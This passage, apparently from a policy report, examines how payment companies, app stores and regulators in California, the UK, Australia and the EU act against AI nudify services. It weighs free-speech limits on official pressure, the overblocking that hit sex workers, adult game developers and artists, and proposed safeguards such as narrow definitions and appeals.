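Daily Journal's *Visa must face trafficking conspiracy claims over Pornhub payments* (2026) attributes the change to stronger allegations that Visa gave Pornhub preferential treatment while knowing that illegal content was widespread there. The same judge therefore reached opposite results depending on whether the plaintiffs alleged more than ordinary card processing. Law360's *Visa Can't Escape Claims It Helped Monetize Child Porn* reports that on the same day as the 2026 ruling, he dismissed claims against hedge funds that had lent money to Pornhub's parent company.

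The July ruling is not a finding that Visa did anything wrong, because at this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. Fleites and 33 women suing as Jane Doe (Payments Dive's count) still have to prove their allegations. Visa also asked the court to punish the plaintiffs' lawyers over the allegations, but Hsu refused on 22 July.

The case would be of limited use to an adult depicted in an AI-generated nude, because it concerns videos of real children and a federal trafficking law that doesn't fit such an image. Under AB 621, she wouldn't need to show that a payment company gave a nudify site preferential treatment. The company would face the presumption if it received adequate evidence about the site and kept processing its sales for 30 days.

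Visa withdrew in 2022 within days of a preliminary ruling, long before any court could decide whether it was liable. This may be the most instructive part of the case for other intermediaries, because a credible legal threat can evidently change a card network's behaviour without a judgment.

### Court orders in the United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act is more cautious than AB 621. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to order other companies to stop dealing with a service that has broken its duties under the Act. A "service restriction order" can apply to payment companies, advertising companies and search engines. If that isn't enough, an "access restriction order" can require internet providers to block the service or app stores to stop offering it.

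Ofcom normally has to show a court that the service is still breaking the rules and that ordinary enforcement has failed or probably would. It can go to court sooner if the risk of harm is serious enough. The court must also find the order proportionate. Because a court makes the decision, a payment company in Britain doesn't have to judge for itself whether a customer is acting illegally, as it might after a notice in California. One set of orders could also cover several kinds of supplier.

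The British procedure depends on which duty the nudify service has broken. A site that publishes pornography must use effective age checks. In November 2025, Ofcom fined Itai Tech, one of the companies San Francisco was suing, £50,000 because its nudify site had no age checks, plus £5,000 for failing to answer a request for information. By then the company had blocked British visitors. But age checks, like the app stores' age ratings, don't protect the women whose photos adults upload, and a nudify service that added age checks would remove one of Ofcom's clearest grounds for seeking an order.

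Ofcom also opened an investigation into X in January 2026, during the Grok scandal, and said that in the most serious cases it could ask a court for an order involving payment, advertising and internet companies. There seems to be no public record of such an order against a nudify service.

### Rules in Australia and the European Union

Australia's eSafety commissioner has had more success against a nudify operator. In September 2025, it formally warned a British-based company whose services received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia and had featured in cases of fake nudes of schoolchildren. The company withdrew from Australia within a few months. The commissioner acted under the same industry standard that led Hugging Face to change its terms.

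This standard covers the most serious illegal material, such as sexual images of children, and the commissioner relied on the risk that people would make such images. It would be harder to use the standard against a service that prevented them but still made nude images of adults. The commissioner can also order search engines to delete links and app stores to remove apps, but these powers also cover the most serious material and generally apply after someone has ignored an earlier removal notice. The Australian government said in September 2025 that it would legislate to restrict access to nudify tools themselves.

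The Digital Services Act contains the European Union's main rules for intermediaries. A host that learns of illegal content must act quickly or risk losing its protection from liability, but the EU can't require it to monitor everything it stores. Content delivery networks and internet providers have broader protection, although courts can still order them to stop a violation. The largest platforms, including Apple's and Google's app stores, must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Payment companies have no comparable duty under this law.

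In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok under the Act. A separate directive requires EU countries to criminalise, by June 2027, creating and publishing a sexual deepfake without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. It also requires them to provide ways to get such pictures removed. These rules suit a picture on a public website better than one that a nudify service sends privately to its customer.

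In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and EU national governments also agreed to amend the AI Act to ban systems for making sexual deepfakes without consent. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this use, so it could apply to a general-purpose editor that would fall outside California's primary-purpose test. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban applies to those that supply or use an AI system, so it does not cover a card processor or domain registrar merely for serving a nudify site.

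| Place | Main power over intermediaries | Known use concerning nudify services |
|---|---|---|
| California | Lawsuits against suppliers that continue for 30 days after a notice | Letters to Apple and Google; no known lawsuit against a supplier |
| United Kingdom | Court orders to withdraw payments, advertising, search results or access | Fine for an operator; no known order against a supplier |
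| Australia | Industry standards, and orders to delete links or remove apps for the most serious material | Warning to an operator, which left the country; new terms at Hugging Face |
| European Union | Duty of hosts to act on illegal content; risk rules for the largest platforms | Investigation of X over Grok; no known penalty for supplying a nudify site |

Regulators have so far had most of their clear successes against operators. They have mainly threatened to use their powers over suppliers, so it is hard to tell how well a formal order would work. The US Take It Down Act requires sites that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't require payment companies or domain registrars to drop the service that made the image.

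### Letters without legal force

Officials can also ask intermediaries to act voluntarily. In August 2025, 47 state and territory attorneys general wrote to nine companies and payment services about fake nudes. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, they asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo how their search engines restricted the pictures and the tools for making them, and suggested directing users away from both, as search engines do with instructions for making bombs. They asked Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Apple Pay and Google Pay how they identified sellers, and asked them to commit to cutting those sellers off.

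The letters contained no orders. Five of the six companies that received the payments letter didn't immediately respond to questions from Payments Dive, and no public account shows how many merchants the companies dropped as a result. Two of the attorneys general described the request very differently. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (2025) says the attorneys general "respectfully request" information and hope to open a conversation. The South Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025) tells the companies to stop helping or face potential legal consequences.

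This difference in tone can matter in court. The First Amendment bars American officials from suppressing lawful speech, whether directly or by threatening the companies a speaker depends on. The leading case involving payment companies is *Backpage v. Dart*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2015.

Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to close the adult section of the advertising site Backpage. He had earlier sued Craigslist over similar ads and lost. This time he wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official letterhead, asking them to block the use of their cards on the site. He cited money-laundering laws and asked each company to name a contact for his office. Both networks dropped Backpage within days.

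The court ordered Dart to stop. It accepted that a sheriff can criticise a website or a card network as strongly as he likes, but found that he had threatened the networks with legal trouble to shut down a site that also carried lawful ads. Judge Richard Posner noted that such a threat works well because the networks had little to lose by dropping one customer. The injunction restrained Dart but didn't require the networks to take Backpage back.

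The Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in *NRA v. Vullo* in 2024. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this would violate the First Amendment if true. Courts commonly distinguish persuasion from coercion by considering the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company saw the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned any consequences for refusing.

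Vullo could still enforce insurance law against real violations. By the same reasoning, San Francisco's legal position is fairly strong when it cites a statute it has the power to enforce and names specific apps that appear to break it. South Carolina's press release comes closer to unconstitutional coercion because it combined a demand with a vague threat. However, it targeted sellers of sexual fakes made without consent, who have a much weaker free-speech claim than Backpage had. The risk of unconstitutional coercion would grow if officials used similar language to make payment companies drop lawful pornography or general-purpose image tools.

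Someone harmed by such pressure may have trouble getting a remedy. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also decided in 2024, the Supreme Court rejected a case about social media posts because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, would probably cause them future harm. The same problem could arise with payment companies, which also have their own policies. In the NRA's case, a lower court held in 2025, after the case was sent back, that Vullo was immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough at the time.

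### The 2025 order on fair access to banking

The federal government has pushed banks in the opposite direction from the attorneys general. In August 2025, the same month as their letters, President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. It says that banks shouldn't refuse customers because of their political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that a bank dislikes for political reasons. It told regulators to stop using "reputation risk" to criticise banks for their choice of customers, and to look for past cases of political exclusion that might deserve a penalty.

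The order doesn't protect a business that breaks the law, so an acquirer can still drop a site that sells fake nudes of real people. It can also refuse a merchant because of fraud or frequent refunds. But the order makes it riskier for a bank to give bad publicity as its only reason for dropping a merchant, and publicity has prompted many of the cut-offs in this field.

A notice under AB 621 could help a cautious bank by giving it a specific legal reason to close a merchant's account and a record of the evidence. The decision is harder when the merchant runs an image editor with both lawful and abusive customers. The bank may face a complaint in California if it keeps the account, and questions from a federal regulator if it closes the account because of the merchant's reputation alone.

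## Effects on lawful users

A bank may find it cheaper to drop a company that offers an image editor than to find out how people use the software. Companies in the bank's position tend to cut off too many customers. Much of the harm falls on people who already have trouble getting paid for lawful sexual work, including performers, erotic artists and game developers.

### Why companies remove too much

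Suppose a payment company earns $100 a year from a small merchant and receives a doubtful notice about it under California's AB 621. One $25,000 penalty would equal 250 years of that income, so even a 1-in-250 chance of a penalty within the year would leave the company with no financial reason to keep the merchant. Investigating the notice might settle the question, but two hours of staff time at $50 an hour would also use up the year's income.

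The payment processor loses only $100 if it drops an innocent merchant, but the merchant may lose a whole business. Nobody normally fines the processor for that mistake.

Adult businesses are also at a disadvantage because customers dispute more of their payments. *Shut Up and Take My Money!* (Beebe, 2022) cites industry estimates of up to 4%, compared with under 1% for low-risk businesses. A specialist processor can charge more to cover this risk, but a company like PayPal can't easily do so because it gets a low rate from its acquirer by promising that all its merchants are low-risk. PayPal cited fraud, not morality, when it stopped handling payments for adult content in 2003.

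A large pornography company can afford a specialist payment processor, but independent performers usually can't, so they have to sell through a bigger platform. The platform decides what they can sell and how much of the revenue they keep.

Banks also worry about their reputations. The OCC (2025), which regulates American national banks, reviewed how the nine largest had treated lawful but controversial customers. American Banker's *OCC says banks limited ties to controversial sectors* reports that the banks' policies called for extra caution with adult film companies, among others. The findings are preliminary, and the review had a political purpose because it carried out President Trump's order on fair banking. But the findings match what the adult industry has reported for years. *Adult Creators Continue to Experience Debanking*, from the Free Speech Coalition, the industry's trade association,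 describes further account closures since the government acknowledged the problem.

### How a rule about consent widens

A company can't reliably tell from a picture whether the person in it is real or whether she agreed to it. To enforce a ban on synthetic NCII, it therefore checks for things it can verify, such as a keyword, a theme or a signed form, and these checks also catch a lot of lawful material.

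Mastercard's 2021 rules required adult sites to keep proof of identity and consent for everyone shown, and not to use search terms that suggested non-consensual activity. Webber (2022), in *The Impact of Mastercard's Adult Content Policy on Adult Content Creators*, found that performers then had to remove consensual role-play about hypnosis, kidnapping and vampires. One respondent couldn't post a scene filmed ten years earlier because they had no copy of the other performer's current ID, although that performer had been an adult when they filmed it.

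Webber and Rébecca Franco later named this process in *The definitional creep* (2025). They argue that payment companies suppress lawful fetish content in the name of consent and safety, in effect writing a worldwide obscenity law to suit their brands. A related study, *Controlling the keys to the Golden City* (2026), also found that the card networks' rules go further than the law requires. It drew on 16 expert interviews and three industry conferences, so it is better evidence of how the rules work than of how many people they affect.

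A ban on synthetic NCII could widen in the same way. A card network might prohibit sexual AI images of real people who haven't consented. A processor that can't check every face might then tell its merchants to ban all realistic sexual AI images. A small site that can't decide what counts as realistic might ban sexual images altogether. Each company would be protecting itself from the one above it, and together they would ban drawings of imaginary people without anyone intending to. Civitai's processors went straight to the broadest ban in January 2025, when they told it to remove all sexual content.

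### What sex workers lost

The most cited evidence on sex workers comes from *Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020), which surveyed people about their lives before and after April 2018, when Backpage closed and FOSTA-SESTA became law. Over one month, 98 people answered online. A partner organisation in Massachusetts then gave an adapted survey to 38 street-based sex workers.

Of the online group, 73.5% said their financial situation had changed since April 2018, and 72.5% said they faced more economic instability. About 81% had difficulty advertising. A third had at some point lost access to a payment processor, including one who never recovered a $500 PayPal balance. Some had also lost websites such as VerifyHim, which they had used to check clients before meeting them and avoid violent ones.

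The street-based group hadn't felt the same immediate effects. In that group, 78% had no bank account, and only 10% had ever been paid for sex work through an online processor.

Blunt and Wolf say their online sample doesn't represent all sex workers. It left out anyone who had lost internet access and probably attracted people with strong views about the law. Only about three quarters of respondents lived in the United States. The survey also couldn't separate the effect of the law from the effects of Backpage's closure or of rules that platforms already had. The results give good reason to believe that many people lost income and safety tools, but they can't be used to estimate how many did nationwide.

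Blunt and Wolf also conclude that the changes increased sex workers' exposure to violence. Their respondents reported feeling less safe, but the survey didn't measure violence before and after the changes. Zeng and colleagues' comparison of cities found no clear effect on violence against women.

Webber's survey deals more directly with payments. It covers 117 adult content creators who responded to a link on Twitter between November 2021 and January 2022, soon after Mastercard's rules took effect. Ninety per cent reported at least one bad effect, but this could be as minor as having to collect an updated ID, so the sales figures are more informative. Eighty-eight people (75%) had noticed a drop in sales, and over half of those (at least 45 people, or 38% of the whole sample) had lost at least half their monthly income.

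Only part of this loss came directly from the rules. Some respondents said customers had left when the subscription site OnlyFans announced a ban on sexual content, which it soon cancelled. Customers who feared losing their purchases stopped buying even on sites that stayed open. Webber also found that Black performers were 3.2 times as likely as white performers to report four or more bad effects. The exact ratio is unreliable because there were so few respondents, but the difference is a good reason to study a larger sample.

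The Free Speech Coalition's *Survey of Financial Discrimination Against Workers in the Adult Entertainment Industry* received 600 responses between December 2022 and April 2023. Of the respondents, 63% had at some time lost an account with a bank or other financial company. Among performers and other creators, 46% had lost a payment app account in the previous 12 months. People who had lost an account had more reason to answer, and the coalition uses the results in its lobbying, so the true rates may be lower, but even half these rates would be high.

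The Pornhub cut-off shows how a payment ban can hurt the wrong people. Beebe cites the sociologist Angela Jones, who points out that only videos from people the site had already verified earned money on Pornhub. The loss of card payments therefore directly hurt those performers, but not people who had anonymously uploaded videos of abuse, since they had no sales to lose. The cut-off may still have helped victims if it contributed to Pornhub's suspension of unverified videos. Beebe also repeats an estimate that up to 250,000 performers lost thousands of dollars a month. This seems too high, since even $1,000 each would add up to $250 million a month.

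### Adult games on Steam and itch.io

In 2025, payment companies' rules affected games that depicted no real people. The campaign against these games began with *No Mercy*, a game about rape and incest that its developer withdrew in April after protests. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, then looked for similar games on Steam, the largest store for PC games, and said it found almost 500 tagged for rape or incest.

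On 11 July, Collective Shout published a letter asking PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other payment companies to stop serving gaming platforms that sold games with themes of rape, incest or child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago* reports that the signatories included leaders of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and Exodus Cry. Both organisations have campaigned against the wider sex industry, and Exodus Cry helped organise the petition to close Pornhub.

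Steam changed its rules four days after the letter and removed some games. On 23 July, itch.io, a much smaller store for independent developers, hid every work marked as adult from its search and browsing pages. Customers could still download what they had bought.

How many games Steam removed is uncertain. Ted Litchfield of PC Gamer found 456 entries in a database of removed and retired games, but these included duplicates, demos and unrelated titles. Collective Shout's count of games with offensive themes is also doubtful, because players assign the tags on Steam, sometimes as a joke. Itch.io reportedly hid more than 20,000 works, or about 1% of its more than 2 million pages. One was *Last Call*, an autobiographical game about surviving domestic abuse that contains no explicit images. Early reports also named *Consume Me*, a game about eating disorders, but itch.io's founder said it had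 never appeared in the site's search results.

The payment companies gave different accounts of their part in this:

| Company | Public position |
|---|---|
| Mastercard | It hadn't evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and it allowed all lawful purchases |
| Visa | It processed legal purchases and made no moral judgments about them |
| Stripe | Its banking partners prevented it from supporting sexually explicit content, although the card networks generally allowed it |
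| PayPal | No reply to 404 Media's questions about the letter |

Valve, the company that owns Steam, disputed the impression left by Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025). In a reply published in GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025), Valve said that Mastercard had spoken to processors and acquirers but not to Valve, although Valve had asked it to. Valve told the processors that it tried to sell only legal games. They rejected this answer, citing Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to its brand.

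Both accounts could be accurate. Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 covers offensive material without serious artistic value and anything else the company considers unacceptable. A processor that fears a fine can demand removals under such a rule without Mastercard naming a game. A developer who objects then has nobody to persuade, because each company can say another made the decision.

Itch.io explained in its *Update on NSFW content* (2025) why it had hidden so much more content than Steam. Steam approves every product page before publication, so it knew roughly which games to look at. Anyone can publish on itch.io, and the site didn't trust its users' tags enough to pick out the prohibited works. It also had little power to resist, because without PayPal it couldn't have paid many of its creators, including those who had never made anything sexual.

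At the end of July, itch.io began listing free adult works again. According to Engadget's *Itch.io starts reindexing free NSFW content*, creators had to tick a "no payments" box and fill in new content warnings. Developers could therefore get a game back into search results only by giving it away. Video Games Chronicle's *Itch.io is relisting free NSFW content today* reports that the site planned to bring back paid works slowly while it negotiated. It is unclear how many paid works have returned since.

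### Artists, researchers and small AI sites

People who use generative models to make lawful erotic art face the same problem as the game developers. Their pictures may show only fictional characters, but they use the same software, and often the same websites, as people who make fake nudes. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* contrasts the games with models on Civitai that had caused actual harm because people used them to make sexual images of real women. But the processors' pressure on Civitai also covered fictional characters.

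Researchers who build detectors for synthetic pictures can also lose material they need. They typically train software on many real and synthetic pictures until it can tell them apart. A detector trained on one model's output may fail on another's, so they need new models or large sets of pictures made with them. If a model-sharing site deletes an abusive model completely, researchers may have to look for a copy in the same archives that abusers use.

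Instead of deleting a model, a site could stop public downloads and keep a copy for approved researchers. It could at least keep a record of what it removed, like the list a reporter used to find Civitai's banned models on Hugging Face.

A small image-generation site is likely to give in even faster than itch.io. If a lawyer would charge more to assess a complaint than the site earns from the disputed feature, the owner will probably remove the feature, and people outside the site may never find out.

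These losses are hard to measure, and there don't seem to be good public figures for artists' income, abandoned research or features that small sites dropped. Civitai's count of people buying its virtual currency doesn't measure what artists earned. Itch.io could provide much better evidence by comparing how sales of its adult works and its other works changed after July 2025.

### The cost of doing nothing

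Victims' advocates reply that inaction also silences people. A woman may stop posting photos, leave a social network or decide not to run for office if strangers can respond to anything she posts with a fake nude of her, as Grok users did. A developer whose lawful game is removed can complain publicly, but a woman who withdraws from public life may not want to explain why.

Slow, careful procedures can also fail victims. Beebe, who strongly criticises the card networks, accepts that many people spent years trying to get videos of their own assaults removed from Pornhub. If the networks had waited for a court to rule on each video, the site might have changed very little.

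Sex workers can be harmed both by misuse of their images and by the loss of payment services. *Safer Digital Intimacy For Sex Workers And Beyond* (Hamilton, Kaptchuk and colleagues, 2024) lists stolen intimate images, closed accounts and blocked payments among the main dangers they face. Some of the most popular AI models of celebrities on Civitai depicted adult performers. A performer could have found a model of herself there, made without her consent, and also lost her own payment account.

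The advocates' argument is a strong reason to act quickly against nudify services, which contribute almost nothing to lawful expression. It is a much weaker reason to remove fictional games or performers' videos of themselves. Some campaigners believe such material encourages real violence against women, but that separate claim needs its own evidence.

### Safeguards that could reduce the damage

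A narrow definition would prevent many of these mistakes. A payment company could prohibit services that make sexual images of identifiable real people without their consent, and leave the regulation of fiction to the law. Under that rule, the processors would have had no reason to object to most of the games on Steam. AB 621's primary-purpose test is narrower still, but it can miss general-purpose editors without filters.

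Even with a good definition, companies will flag many lawful merchants by mistake, because lawful merchants vastly outnumber nudify services. Suppose a processor has 1 million merchants, of which 200 are nudify services. If its software flags 95% of the nudify services and 1% of the other merchants, it will flag 190 nudify services and 9,998 lawful merchants, so about 98% of the flagged merchants will be lawful. These numbers are invented, but any search for something so rare will have a similar problem unless false alarms are extremely uncommon.

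The processor could avoid most of the damage by having someone look at each flagged website before closing the account. At ten minutes per website, that would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A large company can easily afford this but has little financial reason to do it.

Merchants also need to know what they did wrong. When FetLife, a social network for people interested in fetishes, lost its card payments in 2017, one explanation mentioned only "illegal or immoral reasons", according to EFF's *Payment Processors Are Still Policing Your Sex Life* (2017). A website could not work out what to fix from that description. Advance warning is riskier than an explanation, since it gives nudify operators time to move and users time to copy files. A company could close an obvious nudify service immediately and explain why the same day, but give the owner of a general-purpose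 editor a week or two to add a filter.

An appeal is worthwhile only if the person who hears it can reopen the account. In testimony collected by the Free Speech Coalition (2025), a creator says the financial company Charles Schwab closed her account, refused to give a reason and told her there was no appeals process. Appeals also need a deadline, because a small business can fail while it waits. If the merchant wins, the company should release any money it withheld and correct the card network's list of dropped merchants, so that other banks don't reject the merchant because of the mistake.

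Payment companies could publish how many accounts they close for each reason, how many owners appeal and how many get their accounts back. Outsiders could then see whether a rule against fake nudes was mainly affecting performers. Few successful appeals wouldn't prove the closures were right, since some people give up or never learn that they can appeal. An independent check of a random sample of closures would be more reliable.

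Companies do less damage when they act against named services instead of a whole category. San Francisco's letters to Apple and Google listed 13 apps, so a mistake could have affected at most 13, whereas itch.io's decision affected thousands of works that nobody had complained about. Customers have obvious alternatives when a company cuts off one service at a time, but they may have few left if it checks a hundred services individually and then cuts them all off on the same day.

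There is little direct evidence on how well these safeguards would work for payment companies. The safeguards would take time and money, and companies that lose almost nothing by dropping a small customer are unlikely to adopt them all voluntarily. Lawmakers who penalise companies for keeping a nudify service as a customer could also require them to give a written reason and a prompt appeal to any merchant who loses an account as a result.
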